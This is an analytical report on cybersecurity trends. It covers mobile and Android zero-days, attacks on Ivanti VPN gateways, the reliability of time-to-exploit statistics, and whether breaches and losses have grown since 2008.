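Attackers need only a few flaws, so a phone with far fewer of them can still come under attack. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 17 exploited zero-days in mobile devices, including iPhones, in 2023, nine in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Android had seven of the nine in 2024, three of them in components from other companies, according to RedGem's *Google Reports 75 Zero-Days Exploited in 2024*. The counts have not fallen nearly as steeply as memory flaws. However, longer exploit chains inflate them, as they do Apple's. Several chains from 2025 used three or more flaws, and researchers also recovered more complete chains than before.

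There is little sign that phone attackers have moved to logic errors, which memory-safe languages don't prevent. In 2022 memory flaws made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's bulletins but 86% of the critical ones. Over the previous few years, they accounted for 78% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used. A typical logic error in Android's Java code exposes one kind of information to an app already on the phone, while a memory error can give an attacker access to everything the attacked program can reach.

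The bigger change is in whose memory errors attackers use. The designer of a phone's graphics chip supplies its driver, the software that operates the chip. The driver runs in the core of the system, and ordinary apps can reach it directly. Older attacks often had to take over a privileged system program before they could reach a flaw in the core, but a flaw in the graphics driver makes that step unnecessary. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *The Doom of Device Drivers* that four of five Android compromises in Google's 2023 review went through graphics drivers. Charrier and colleagues describe two exploit chains from 2025 that escaped the Chrome browser's sandbox through Qualcomm's and Arm's graphics software. According to CyberScoop, Google warned in March 2026 of attacks on a memory flaw, affecting 234 chipsets, in a Qualcomm display component.

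Phone makers add weak points of their own. Attackers used malicious image files to exploit a C++ library that Samsung phones use to read pictures. The library ran without a sandbox and lacked some standard protections, so one memory flaw gave them access to all the photos and videos on the phone. They could get what they wanted without controlling the whole device, so they didn't need a full exploit chain.

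One 2025 exploit used a memory flaw in Google's own code to get from Chrome to system-level privileges. The flaw was in Android's runtime, the software that runs Java apps. Java code is memory-safe, but the code it depends on may not be.

Attackers can exploit a known flaw for a long time on phones that never receive the fix. Google (2023) found that the gaps between a component supplier's fix and the phone maker's update were longer and more common on Android than elsewhere. During such a gap, attackers can use a publicly known flaw like a zero-day.

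Maar and colleagues checked the software of 131 phones from seven makers, all released between October 2022 and December 2024, for missing fixes to known flaws in chip drivers that any app can reach. In December 2024, 59.1% of the phones were open to at least one highly critical flaw. An attacker would first need to run code on the phone, for instance through a malicious app. Makers mostly dealt with the flaws by releasing new models rather than updating existing ones, and phones with MediaTek chips waited more than twice as long for fixes as those with Qualcomm chips. Older phones, which are less likely to get updates, are probably worse off.

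Hardening Android's new code therefore seems to have made one part of the phone much more secure without yet making attacks on phones rare. Google has started on neighbouring parts, shipping its first Rust driver and working with Arm on a Rust graphics driver. These drivers will reach people as they buy new phones.

### Old code and AI

Google's case for leaving old code alone depends on that code having few flaws left. The decades-old flaws that AI models found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg weaken that premise, because a curve fitted to past discoveries excludes flaws that older methods would never have found.

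In the worked example, the system that changed only its new code had 53 flaws left after five years. Suppose it also had 100 old flaws that earlier methods almost never found. A model that could find those too would have 153 flaws to find, nearly three times as many as the system's owner thought. The search may not need a leading model. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) used small models on a desktop-class Nvidia machine to look for memory-safety flaws, and open-source maintainers have fixed some of those it reported.

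The same example makes it more urgent to change how programmers write new code. If AI finds half of the remaining flaws each year and defenders fix them, 153 flaws shrink to about 10 in four years, provided that programmers add no new ones. If they add 100 a year, the total never falls much below 100. Meanwhile, attackers can run the same search, so old code may be more dangerous for a few years than Google's argument implied.

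AI could also make it practical to replace the old code. *His2Trans* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that translates whole C projects into Rust. In the example, rewriting the old code at the start as well as changing the new code would leave 27 flaws after five years. Without the rewrite, 53 would remain, or 153 if the old code has the hidden flaws.

Translating C into Rust has its own risks. C programs share references in ways that Rust's compiler rejects, and the easiest workaround is to put the translated code in unsafe blocks, which keeps much of the danger of memory errors. A translation is also new code and may introduce logic errors, whereas people have had years of use in which to notice such errors in the old code.

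That favours starting with small components that handle untrusted data. Google has done this in Chromium, where Rust code now reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON data. Android's video decoders look like good candidates after the flaws of November and December 2026. The chip drivers would benefit too, but only their makers can ship new versions, and many of the phones in the study by Maar and colleagues had not received patches for the existing drivers.

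## Firewalls, VPN gateways and the time from patch to exploitation

Companies connect their networks to the internet through a firewall, which decides what traffic to let in, and often a VPN (virtual private network) gateway, which lets employees in from outside over an encrypted connection. These machines and routers are called edge devices. Exploits for them are cheap compared with others on the exploit market. According to *State of Exploitation 2026*, a review by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), attackers targeted edge devices more than any other technology in 2025.

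### Why attackers choose edge devices

An edge device has to accept connections from the internet, so an attacker can reach it without first fooling an employee. An attacker who controls the device can watch the traffic passing through it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a group, resembling the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon, that broke into telecommunications companies. The group used the network devices' own traffic-copying feature to collect passwords that other systems sent unencrypted.

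Companies also watch these devices less closely than their computers, because the monitoring software that catches intruders on laptops and servers does not run on most edge devices. According to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, the devices also have little storage, which leaves investigators few traces. Some malware on them survives a restart. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), intrusions that used one such program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. The record of the break-in is therefore usually gone by the time anyone notices.

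Updating an edge device can cut off everyone who depends on it, so owners postpone updates, and some have forgotten that they own the device. The software can also be very old. In 2024 the security company Eclypsium took apart the software of a VPN gateway sold by Ivanti and found an operating system that had been unsupported since 2020 and a version of the Perl programming language from 2001.

Many of the flaws are basic. Charrier and colleagues found that attackers often exploited missing checks on what a user types or is allowed to do. In a command injection, for example, the device runs an attacker's text as if it were an administrator's command. Such a flaw can give the attacker reliable control without the difficult memory manipulation that a phone exploit needs.

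### Ivanti's VPN gateway

Ivanti acquired the gateway when it bought Pulse Secure in late 2020, and later renamed it Connect Secure. Criminals had already profited from attacks on it. Pulse Secure patched a serious flaw in April 2019, but the currency-exchange firm Travelex left its gateways unpatched for months, and a ransomware gang crippled the firm on New Year's Eve that year.

In April 2021 Mandiant reported that at least two groups, one with suspected ties to the Chinese state, had used a zero-day in the gateway to spy on US defence companies and others. Ivanti released a patch about two weeks later. It also offered a tool that checks whether an intruder has altered the device's files.

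A worse emergency followed on 10 January 2024, when Ivanti disclosed two zero-days that attackers were combining to take over its gateways without a password. The security company Volexity had traced the attacks back to early December, and by mid-January it had counted more than 1,700 hacked gateways. Spies used the flaws first, and criminals who wanted to mine cryptocurrency joined them. Ivanti released the first patches on 31 January, the same day CISA ordered US federal agencies to disconnect the product within two days. CISA had to take two of its own systems offline after intruders got in the same way.

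Two more attacks came to light in 2025. In January Ivanti disclosed a zero-day that UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group, had been exploiting since mid-December. In April it warned of a flaw it had patched in February, when it thought the bug could not give an attacker control. UNC5221 probably learned from studying the patch that it could, and had been attacking unpatched gateways since mid-March.

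| Disclosed | First known attack | First patch | Days from patch to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | by 20 April 2021 | 3 May 2021 | −13 or earlier |
| January 2024 | 3 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | −59 |
| January 2025 | mid-December 2024 | 8 January 2025 | about −24 |
| April 2025 | mid-March 2025 | 11 February 2025 | about +32 |

The response in 2021 did little to make the next attack harder. The 2024 attackers even tampered with the checking tool so that it would miss their changes. In April 2024 Ivanti's chief executive promised to overhaul how the company built its products. Patches did come faster, and the January 2025 patch was released on the day of disclosure. But both 2025 flaws were buffer overflows, a type of memory error that phone makers had spent years making harder to exploit.

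Ivanti hardened the gateway more deeply in version 25, released later in 2025. The company says this version runs on a current Linux system that restricts what each program can do. It came out more than four years after the first emergency, and owners benefit only once they switch to it. Attackers have meanwhile exploited other Ivanti products. In January 2026 the company disclosed two zero-days that attackers had used against its software for managing employees' phones.

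Protections inside an edge device can delay exploitation. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* compares two flaws from 2023. Attackers exploited a simple login flaw in a WordPress payment add-on soon after exploit code appeared. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, although it also received immediate attention and public exploits. Mandiant's analysts thought the usual memory protections and the device's unusual way of scrambling data made the Fortinet flaw slow and unreliable to attack.

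### How Mandiant measures time to exploit

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is Mandiant's time to exploit, the average number of days between a flaw's patch and the first reported attack. The first three averages below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and the last two from Help Net Security's article on the 2026 report. The zero-day shares come from Mandiant's 2020 analysis and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

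| Period | Average time to exploit | Share first exploited as zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 61–62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

A few early attacks can lower an average a lot, so the fall in this series doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have become much faster. Ivanti's four cases average −16 days, but without the January 2024 attack the average is about −2.

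Late attacks have an even larger effect on the average. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) described the 60 flaws behind Mandiant's early work. Attackers first exploited at least two of them in 2019, years after the patches, and their CVE numbers date from 2010 and 2012. If the delays were eight and six years, those two flaws alone would add about 85 days to an average over 60 flaws. For the average to be 63 days, attackers would have had to exploit the other 58 flaws about 23 days before the patch on average. Mandiant may have left the two out, but the example shows that a 63-day average may be a poor guide to a typical attack.

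The 138 flaws in the 2023 sample had all become public that year, and Mandiant published the results in October 2024, so the sample could not include a delay of eight years. Mandiant also excluded 15 of the flaws as statistical outliers, and said that including them would have raised the average from five days to 47.

Zero-days are also hard to count. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, posted by the Google community manager matthewnichols (2024), excluded products that their makers no longer support. Even for supported products, it can be hard to decide whether a flaw was a zero-day when it was exploited. Help Net Security reports Mandiant's finding that UNC5221 exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product over three months, which fits the two Ivanti attacks of 2025. But a patch for the second flaw had already been out for a month, though owners had not been warned that it fixed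 a dangerous flaw.

A rising share of zero-days lowers the average time from patch to exploitation even if no attacker speeds up. Suppose attackers exploit n-days an average of 50 days after the patch and zero-days an average of 10 days before it. If 60% of the flaws are zero-days, the overall average is 14 days. If 80% are, it is 2 days. The share could rise because attackers find more zero-days or because defenders detect more attacks that used to go unnoticed. CPO Magazine attributes the 2023 rise partly to better detection.

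In the 2018–2019 sample, 42% of the flaws were n-days. Attackers exploited 12% of all the flaws within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, or about 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, the n-day figures were 29% and 56%. Early exploitation of n-days was therefore no faster in 2023 than in 2018–2019, while the average time to exploitation for all flaws fell from 63 days to five.

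Very late attacks did become less common. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the n-days took more than six months to come under attack, compared with two of 41 in 2023. Part of this decline may be real, but the later study also had less time to observe late attacks.

These are small samples, and both rely on the first reported attack. When a report gives only "mid-July", Mandiant uses the latest plausible date, so true times to exploit are probably shorter in every year. The negative averages for 2024 and 2025 show that attacks before a patch now strongly affect Mandiant's results, but a minority of long-running secret attacks could produce those averages even if the typical flaw isn't attacked a week before its patch.

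### Figures from other security companies

Flashpoint, another security company, measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44* gives the yearly averages. They fall even more steeply than Mandiant's, but attackers have had less time to exploit the newer flaws late. The last two columns assume that Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure. In that case, a flaw from the middle of 2020 had about 2,010 days to be exploited by the end of 2025, and one from the middle of 2025 had only about 180.

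| Year | Flashpoint's average | Days available by the end of 2025 | Average as a share of days available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 745 | 2,010 | 37% |
| 2021 | 518 | 1,640 | 32% |
| 2022 | 405 | 1,280 | 32% |
| 2023 | 296 | 910 | 33% |
| 2024 | 115 | 550 | 21% |
| 2025 | 44 | 180 | 24% |

Between 2021 and 2023, the average time from patch to exploitation fell by 43% but stayed at about a third of the time available. Much of the decline could therefore be because newer flaws have had less time to be exploited. In 2024 and 2025 the average was a smaller share of the time available, so attackers may also have become somewhat faster. A fairer comparison would cover the same period for each year's flaws, such as the share exploited within 90 days.

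Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* also found that n-days made up more than 80% of the known exploited flaws it had tracked over four years. Mandiant's 2023 figure was 30%. VulnCheck's data are closer to Flashpoint's, with about 29% of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day their CVE was published in 2025, up from 24%. Even that figure overstates the share of zero-days because, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, makers sometimes announce a flaw before it has a CVE number, and attacks can start in between. Mandiant's sample probably gives more weight to the skilled intruders its investigators are hired to deal with, while the broader lists include many attacks on old, cheap targets.

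Rapid7, which sells tools for finding unpatched systems, reported that the mean time to exploit for serious flaws fell from 61 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). The median time from a flaw's publication to its inclusion in CISA's KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, but this measure also depends on how quickly CISA confirms an attack and adds the flaw.

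For the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 reported an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71% of exploitation starting in the first week (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A report on a single quarter may leave out the slowest cases, so the ninefold drop from 28.5 days in less than a year may overstate the acceleration. The share exploited within a week is a steadier measure. TechTarget reported that it was already 56% in Rapid7's 2022 data, in which the median time to exploitation was one day.

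Of the 43 serious flaws that Rapid7 saw newly exploited that quarter, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user, which makes them useful for attacking internet-facing devices. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved operational use of AI, so AI can't explain much of the speed of exploitation yet.

CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors customers' computers, measures the time to exploitation from the release of public exploit code. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reported that 91% of the exploited flaws with such code came under attack within 48 hours. That percentage excludes flaws that attackers did not exploit, and in Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of flaws with public exploit code had no known attacks. Such speed is also not entirely new, since Metrick and colleagues listed nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that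 attackers exploited within two days of the code's release, two of them in a Cisco security device.

### Zero-days and the move to softer targets

Yearly counts of zero-days used in real attacks vary by source. Google's researchers and Mandiant kept separate tallies until Google bought Mandiant and the two combined their work. The first two columns come from Google (2023) and from Sadowski and Charrier (2023), in *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*. The combined counts come from Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) and Charrier and colleagues.

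| Year | Google's researchers | Mandiant | Combined count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 69 | 81 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | 55 | 63 |
| 2023 | – | – | 97, later 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | 75, later 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | 90 |

Google's annual totals have shown no clear trend since 2021, though they remain higher than before that year. Google also revises them as researchers discover old attacks. In 2026 it called the 2023 total of 100 a record, which suggests that it had revised the 2021 total of 106. Google warned in 2023 that such a count alone is a poor guide to security, because better and worse defence can each raise or lower it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but Google has yet to publish a count for the whole of 2026.

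The mix of targets has changed more than the total number of zero-days. Products for businesses accounted for about 37% of zero-days in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Their count rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, while zero-days in products for ordinary users fell from about 62 to 47. Browsers accounted for less than 10% in 2025, a historic low. Google credits browser hardening but notes that attackers have also become better at hiding.

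Attackers have moved only partly from personal devices to security and networking products. Those products accounted for about 20 zero-days in 2024 and 21 in 2025, so most of the latest rise was in other business software. Fourteen of the 21 affected edge devices, which Google thinks is an undercount because they are hard to monitor. Attackers also kept targeting personal devices, and zero-days in operating systems, including those of phones, rose from 33 in 2023 to 39 in 2025.

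Spyware companies and their customers target particular people, so they keep paying for phone exploits, while traditional state espionage groups mostly want access to organisations. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to the state groups. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to the state groups were in edge and security devices. Google linked at least ten zero-days to Chinese groups in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. One of these groups, UNC3886, exploited a router flaw, and others used BRICKSTORM to break into technology companies, where they may have stolen source code that could help them find new flaws.

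Criminals used nine zero-days in 2025, up from five the year before. The largest campaign targeted Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to manage their finances and supplies. Attackers claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion group exploited it as early as 9 August, weeks before a patch, then emailed executives claiming to have stolen their companies' data. Criminals can extort money from almost any company with valuable data, so of all these attackers they have the most reason to switch to whatever is easiest to break into.

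### Faster attackers or faster patching?

If time to exploit really has fallen, despite the problems with the averages, attackers may be gaining on defenders. Charrier and colleagues saw signs of this among Chinese espionage groups, which used to guard their exploits closely. More of these groups now attack the same flaw soon after its disclosure, which suggests that they have become quicker at developing and sharing exploits.

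The other reading is that the time to exploit has shortened partly because defenders have forced attackers to hurry. If owners install patches sooner, an attacker who waits a month finds few victims left. CPO Magazine reported that Mandiant had specific evidence of attackers deliberately speeding up to beat expected patching cycles.

The two readings make different predictions about how long owners remain exposed, which is roughly

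exposure = time to patch − time to exploit

Whether attackers or defenders have gained depends on how quickly owners patch as well as how quickly attacks start. Suppose the typical owner takes 120 days to install a patch and attacks start 30 days after its release, leaving 90 days of exposure. If attacks later start after three days and owners patch after 40, exposure falls to 37 days, even though attackers are ten times faster. If owners still take 120 days, exposure rises to 117 days.

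The available patching figures support the first reading. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. Compared with Rapid7's three days, that would leave a typical owner exposed for about 84 days, so an attacker has little reason to rush to reach typical victims. The attacker may still need to hurry to reach the best-run companies, which patch within days, or to get in before rival attackers.

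A second figure makes patching look slower than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reported data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of the unpatched serious flaws were at least 90 days old. Flaws that a firm fixes quickly drop out of that count, while neglected ones accumulate. For example, a firm that discovers 100 flaws a month, patches 95 within a week and never patches the other five would have about 320 open flaws after five years. Of these, 285, or 89%, would be more than 90 days old, a share similar to those in Detectify's data, even though the firm patches nearly everything promptly.

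A single year's median can't show whether patching has sped up. Researchers would need the median for the same firms over several years, with edge devices counted separately, because an owner may patch an office program in a day and leave a firewall for the next maintenance weekend. They would also need to know what share of devices attackers had entered before the owner installed the patch. If both patching times and that share fell, defenders would be outpacing attackers. Faster patching still wouldn't stop zero-day attacks. Ivanti's customers could have installed every patch on the day it came out and still been open to attack for eight weeks in the winter of 2023–2024.

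## Breaches and losses since 2008

Faster attacks and slow patching matter to victims only if they lead to more break-ins or costlier ones. In July 2025 Healey and Jain asked whether better defence had reduced that harm. Their framework, from a Columbia University project, sorts published security statistics into threat (what attackers have to do to succeed), vulnerability (how weak the targets are) and consequence (how much harm follows). For each statistic, the project set out how it should change if defenders were gaining.

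The table gives the main expectations and the figures that Healey and Jain collected, mostly from security companies. The incident and loss figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored.

| Group | If defenders are gaining | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Victims catch intruders sooner | Median of over 400 days in 2011, about a dozen by 2025 |
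| Threat | Attackers have to hack instead of tricking people | Breaches that relied on tricking someone fell by about 25% |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer serious flaws | Programs free of the ten best-known kinds of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Owners fix flaws faster | Median for serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024 |
| Consequence | Fewer incidents | About 6.5 times as many each quarter as in 2008 |
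| Consequence | Smaller losses | Median loss about 15 times higher than in 2008 |
| Consequence | Fewer national emergencies | None declared before 2015, and a growing number since |

Healey and Jain concluded that threat and vulnerability had improved for defenders but that consequence mostly had not. Insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were the only consequence measure that was clearly falling. They found no solid figures for deaths.

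Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), in *Is Defense Winning?*, an earlier presentation of the project, conceded that many of the indicators are ambiguous on their own. For instance, the project counts rising zero-day prices as a sign of success, but richer buyers and demands for exclusivity also raise prices. It therefore checks whether figures from different sources move in the same direction.

That check fails if the sources share a bias, and several of these do. Veracode, which supplied the software figures, scans its customers' programs. Cobalt, which supplied the repair times, tests companies that hire it, and Mandiant investigates break-ins at organisations that can pay for its help. But the incident counts cover any organisation whose trouble became public. Some of the gap between better defence and worse consequences may therefore exist because the figures describe different organisations.

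### How long intruders go unnoticed

In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, Healey (2024) called detection time perhaps the best existing indicator and said attackers were losing on it. The usual measure is Mandiant's median dwell time, the number of days an intruder stays in a network before detection. The median fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

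Ransomware can lower this figure without any improvement in defence, because attackers have to announce themselves to collect a ransom. Mandiant reports that attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025. But the median had already fallen from over 400 days to 146 by 2015, and the Cyentia Institute dates ransomware's rapid rise to about 2019. Healey and Jain also find that the decline remains when they control for ransomware, so most of it probably has other causes.

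The small rise in median dwell time since 2023 looks more like a change in who the intruders were. Mandiant attributed it mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies to gain access. The median dwell time was 122 days for each. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Over the same period, the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

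Catching intruders sooner helps only if it happens before they finish. Noticing an intruder on day 14 stops one who needs 60 days to find and copy valuable data, but not one who needs two. Criminals often split the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the theft or extortion, and the handoff has become faster. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Dwell time also excludes intruders who have not been caught.

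### How intruders get in

If defence is improving, attackers should have to switch from easy methods, such as logging in with a stolen password, to harder ones, such as exploits. Mandiant's figures seem to fit this pattern. In 2025, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of cases, and stolen passwords accounted for only 9%. Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by phone rose to 11%. Phone phishing is probably more work, because it takes a live conversation with each victim.

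Other sources report different results. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. They blamed malicious email or phishing for half of the incidents and exploited flaws for only 18%, down 14 percentage points from the year before. In the Cyentia Institute's records of public incidents of all kinds, abuse of valid accounts has been the most common method for the past decade, used in 43% to 60% of incidents with a known method.

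Differences between the samples explain some of this. Victims hire Mandiant for difficult cases, while Sophos asked only about ransomware. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common way in was an earlier break-in by someone else (30%), so a victim may know who delivered the ransomware but not how the first intruder got in.

A rise in exploits' share of incidents isn't necessarily good news either. Exploiting a basic flaw in a firewall or VPN gateway may sometimes take less skill than stealing a well-protected password. The Cyentia Institute found that attacks on internet-facing applications rose from single digits to a peak of 38% of incidents, and thinks the likely reason is that companies now expose more systems to the internet. If so, attackers moved to exploits because they had more systems to attack, not because better defenses forced them to.

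### Counting incidents and losses

The Cyentia Institute's study draws on more than 150,000 incidents that the data company Zywave compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and other public sources. Between 2008 and 2024, reported incidents rose from about 450 to about 3,000 a quarter. A typical firm's estimated chance of having at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. The median loss, in 2024 dollars, rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue.

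Laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches explain part of the increase in incidents, according to the study. They can't easily explain the rise in losses, because they add many minor incidents to the record, which lowers the median. This is probably why the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse has fallen from about $150,000 to $6,900.

But the fifteenfold rise in losses is the steepest available reading of the data. The $2.9 million is the end of a fitted trend line, while the median recorded loss for 2024 was $950,000, about five times the trend line's starting point. Most incidents in the records have no loss figure. The choice of source matters even more. The study also looked at 2024 incidents that the news-monitoring company Feedly had picked up, and their median loss was $28.5 million, because the news media mostly cover disasters.

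The chance of an incident is also easy to misread. Nobody knows how many organisations exist, so the study counts only firms that appear in its incident records. For example, if the records contain 10,000 firms and 930 of them have an incident in a given year, the chance is 9.3%. If another 90,000 firms have never had a public incident, the chance for all firms is only 0.93%. And if the list of firms is the same for every year, a firm founded in 2015 counts as having had no incident in 2008, which makes the early years look safer than they were.

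IBM's yearly survey has a similar limit, because it covers only organisations that have had a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 of them, whose breaches exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records each, so the sample contains no giant thefts. The global average cost of a breach fell in 2025 while the American average reached a record, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) put the global average at $4.99 million, up 12% and the highest yet.

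The starting year affects the trend too. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cites an estimate by Tom Johansmeyer that worms such as Code Red and Slammer caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. That is over $40 billion a year, on a much smaller internet. Losses were near a peak in 2003, but a record that begins in 2008 misses it because Microsoft's reforms had already made such worms rarer. Healey credits those reforms with reducing vulnerability across the whole internet, so in at least one case hardening was followed by less harm.

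Some losses have also fallen since 2008. The 90th-percentile loss from system intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million, and the median loss for retailers fell from $6.5 million to $142,000. The Cyentia Institute suspects that chip cards and the payment-card industry's security rules limited how much data thieves could steal from retailers. But the median loss from ransomware rose about twentyfold, to $3.2 million.

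### Dividing by the size of the digital economy

Far more business runs through computers than in 2008, so incidents would have become more common even if every system had stayed equally hard to attack. Reported incidents grew by about 12% a year. If the digital economy grew by 10% a year, it was 4.6 times larger by 2024, and incidents per dollar of digital business rose by about 40%. If it grew by 15% a year, it was 9.4 times larger, and incidents per dollar fell by about 30%. The 10% and 15% rates are invented, but economists define the digital economy in many ways, and the choice of definition could determine whether incidents per dollar rose or fell.

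The rise in losses is harder to explain away. If there were 6.5 times as many incidents and each cost five times as much, total losses rose about 33-fold. Losses per dollar of digital business would have risen sevenfold under the lower growth rate and about 3.5-fold under the higher one. This overstates the rise, because many of the extra incidents are minor and firms would once have kept quiet about them. Still, even under the higher growth rate, better reporting would have to account for more than 70% of the increase in total losses for losses per dollar not to have risen.

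Dividing by the number of firms of each size changes the result more. The Cyentia Institute compares each size group's incidents with the number of firms in it and describes the result as incidents per firm. That can't be literally right, because the 2009 figure for the largest firms is 3,600, while the whole record held only about 1,800 incidents a year at the 2008 rate. The figures make sense as a group's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, so that 1 means a proportionate share. On that reading, multiplying the change in each figure by 6.5 gives the change in incidents per firm.

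| Annual revenue | Figure in 2009 | Figure in 2024 | Change in incidents per firm, same number of firms | Change if the number of firms doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 14 times | 7 times |
| $10–100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 times | 4.3 times |
| $100 million–1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| $1–10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.9 times | 0.9 times |
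| $10–100 billion | 530 | 77 | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 1.1 times | 0.6 times |

If the number of firms stayed the same, the rate for the very largest companies hardly changed. If the number of firms doubled, the rate fell for every group above $1 billion. The overall trend therefore depends on the assumed number of firms, but small firms fared much worse than large ones under both assumptions.

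The study's estimates of the chance of at least one incident show the same pattern. The chance more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million and fell by a third for those above $100 billion, although the study's summary gives the drop as 50%. Healey and Jain used the one-third figure for "the largest companies", but it covers only firms above $100 billion, not all those above $1 billion.

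### Ransoms and insurance claims

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments through public records, estimated that ransomware gangs received $820 million in 2025. That was 8% less than in 2024 and somewhat below the totals for 2020 and 2021, although the number of victims rose by 50%.

The decline may disappear as the figures are revised. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If the 2025 total grows by the same proportion, it will reach $900 million, slightly more than in 2024. The revision also reduces the 35% fall in 2024, which Healey and Jain cite, to about 29%.

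The share of victims who pay ransoms seems to have fallen, from 79% in 2022 to 64% in 2024, according to Computing, and to 28% in 2025. Part of the last drop may come from how analysts count victims, since many reported attacks are the gangs' own claims. If the number of claims rose by half and the same number of victims paid, the share would fall from 64% to 43% without any more victims refusing. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.

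Counts of ransomware victims differ by source. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) recorded 6,256 in the first half of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 in the first quarter, or about 4,200 per half-year at that pace. Check Point's figure was 12% below the previous quarter's record but more than twice the figure for early 2024.

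Under the Columbia framework, lower profits should drive small gangs out of business and leave a few large ones. The cases that S-RM, a security consultancy, handled in 2025 partly match this prediction. According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), two established gangs, Akira and Qilin, accounted for almost half of the ransomware incidents, but many new gangs had also appeared. Some of the new gangs were short-lived. One, VanHelsing, collapsed after a developer stole the money and the decryption keys, which is at least consistent with the framework's prediction that criminals will trust each other less.

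Ransomware gangs' earnings are a poor measure of the harm they do. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times all known ransomware payments that year. A victim that refuses to pay may lose more from halted production than the ransom would have cost, so harm can rise while payments fall.

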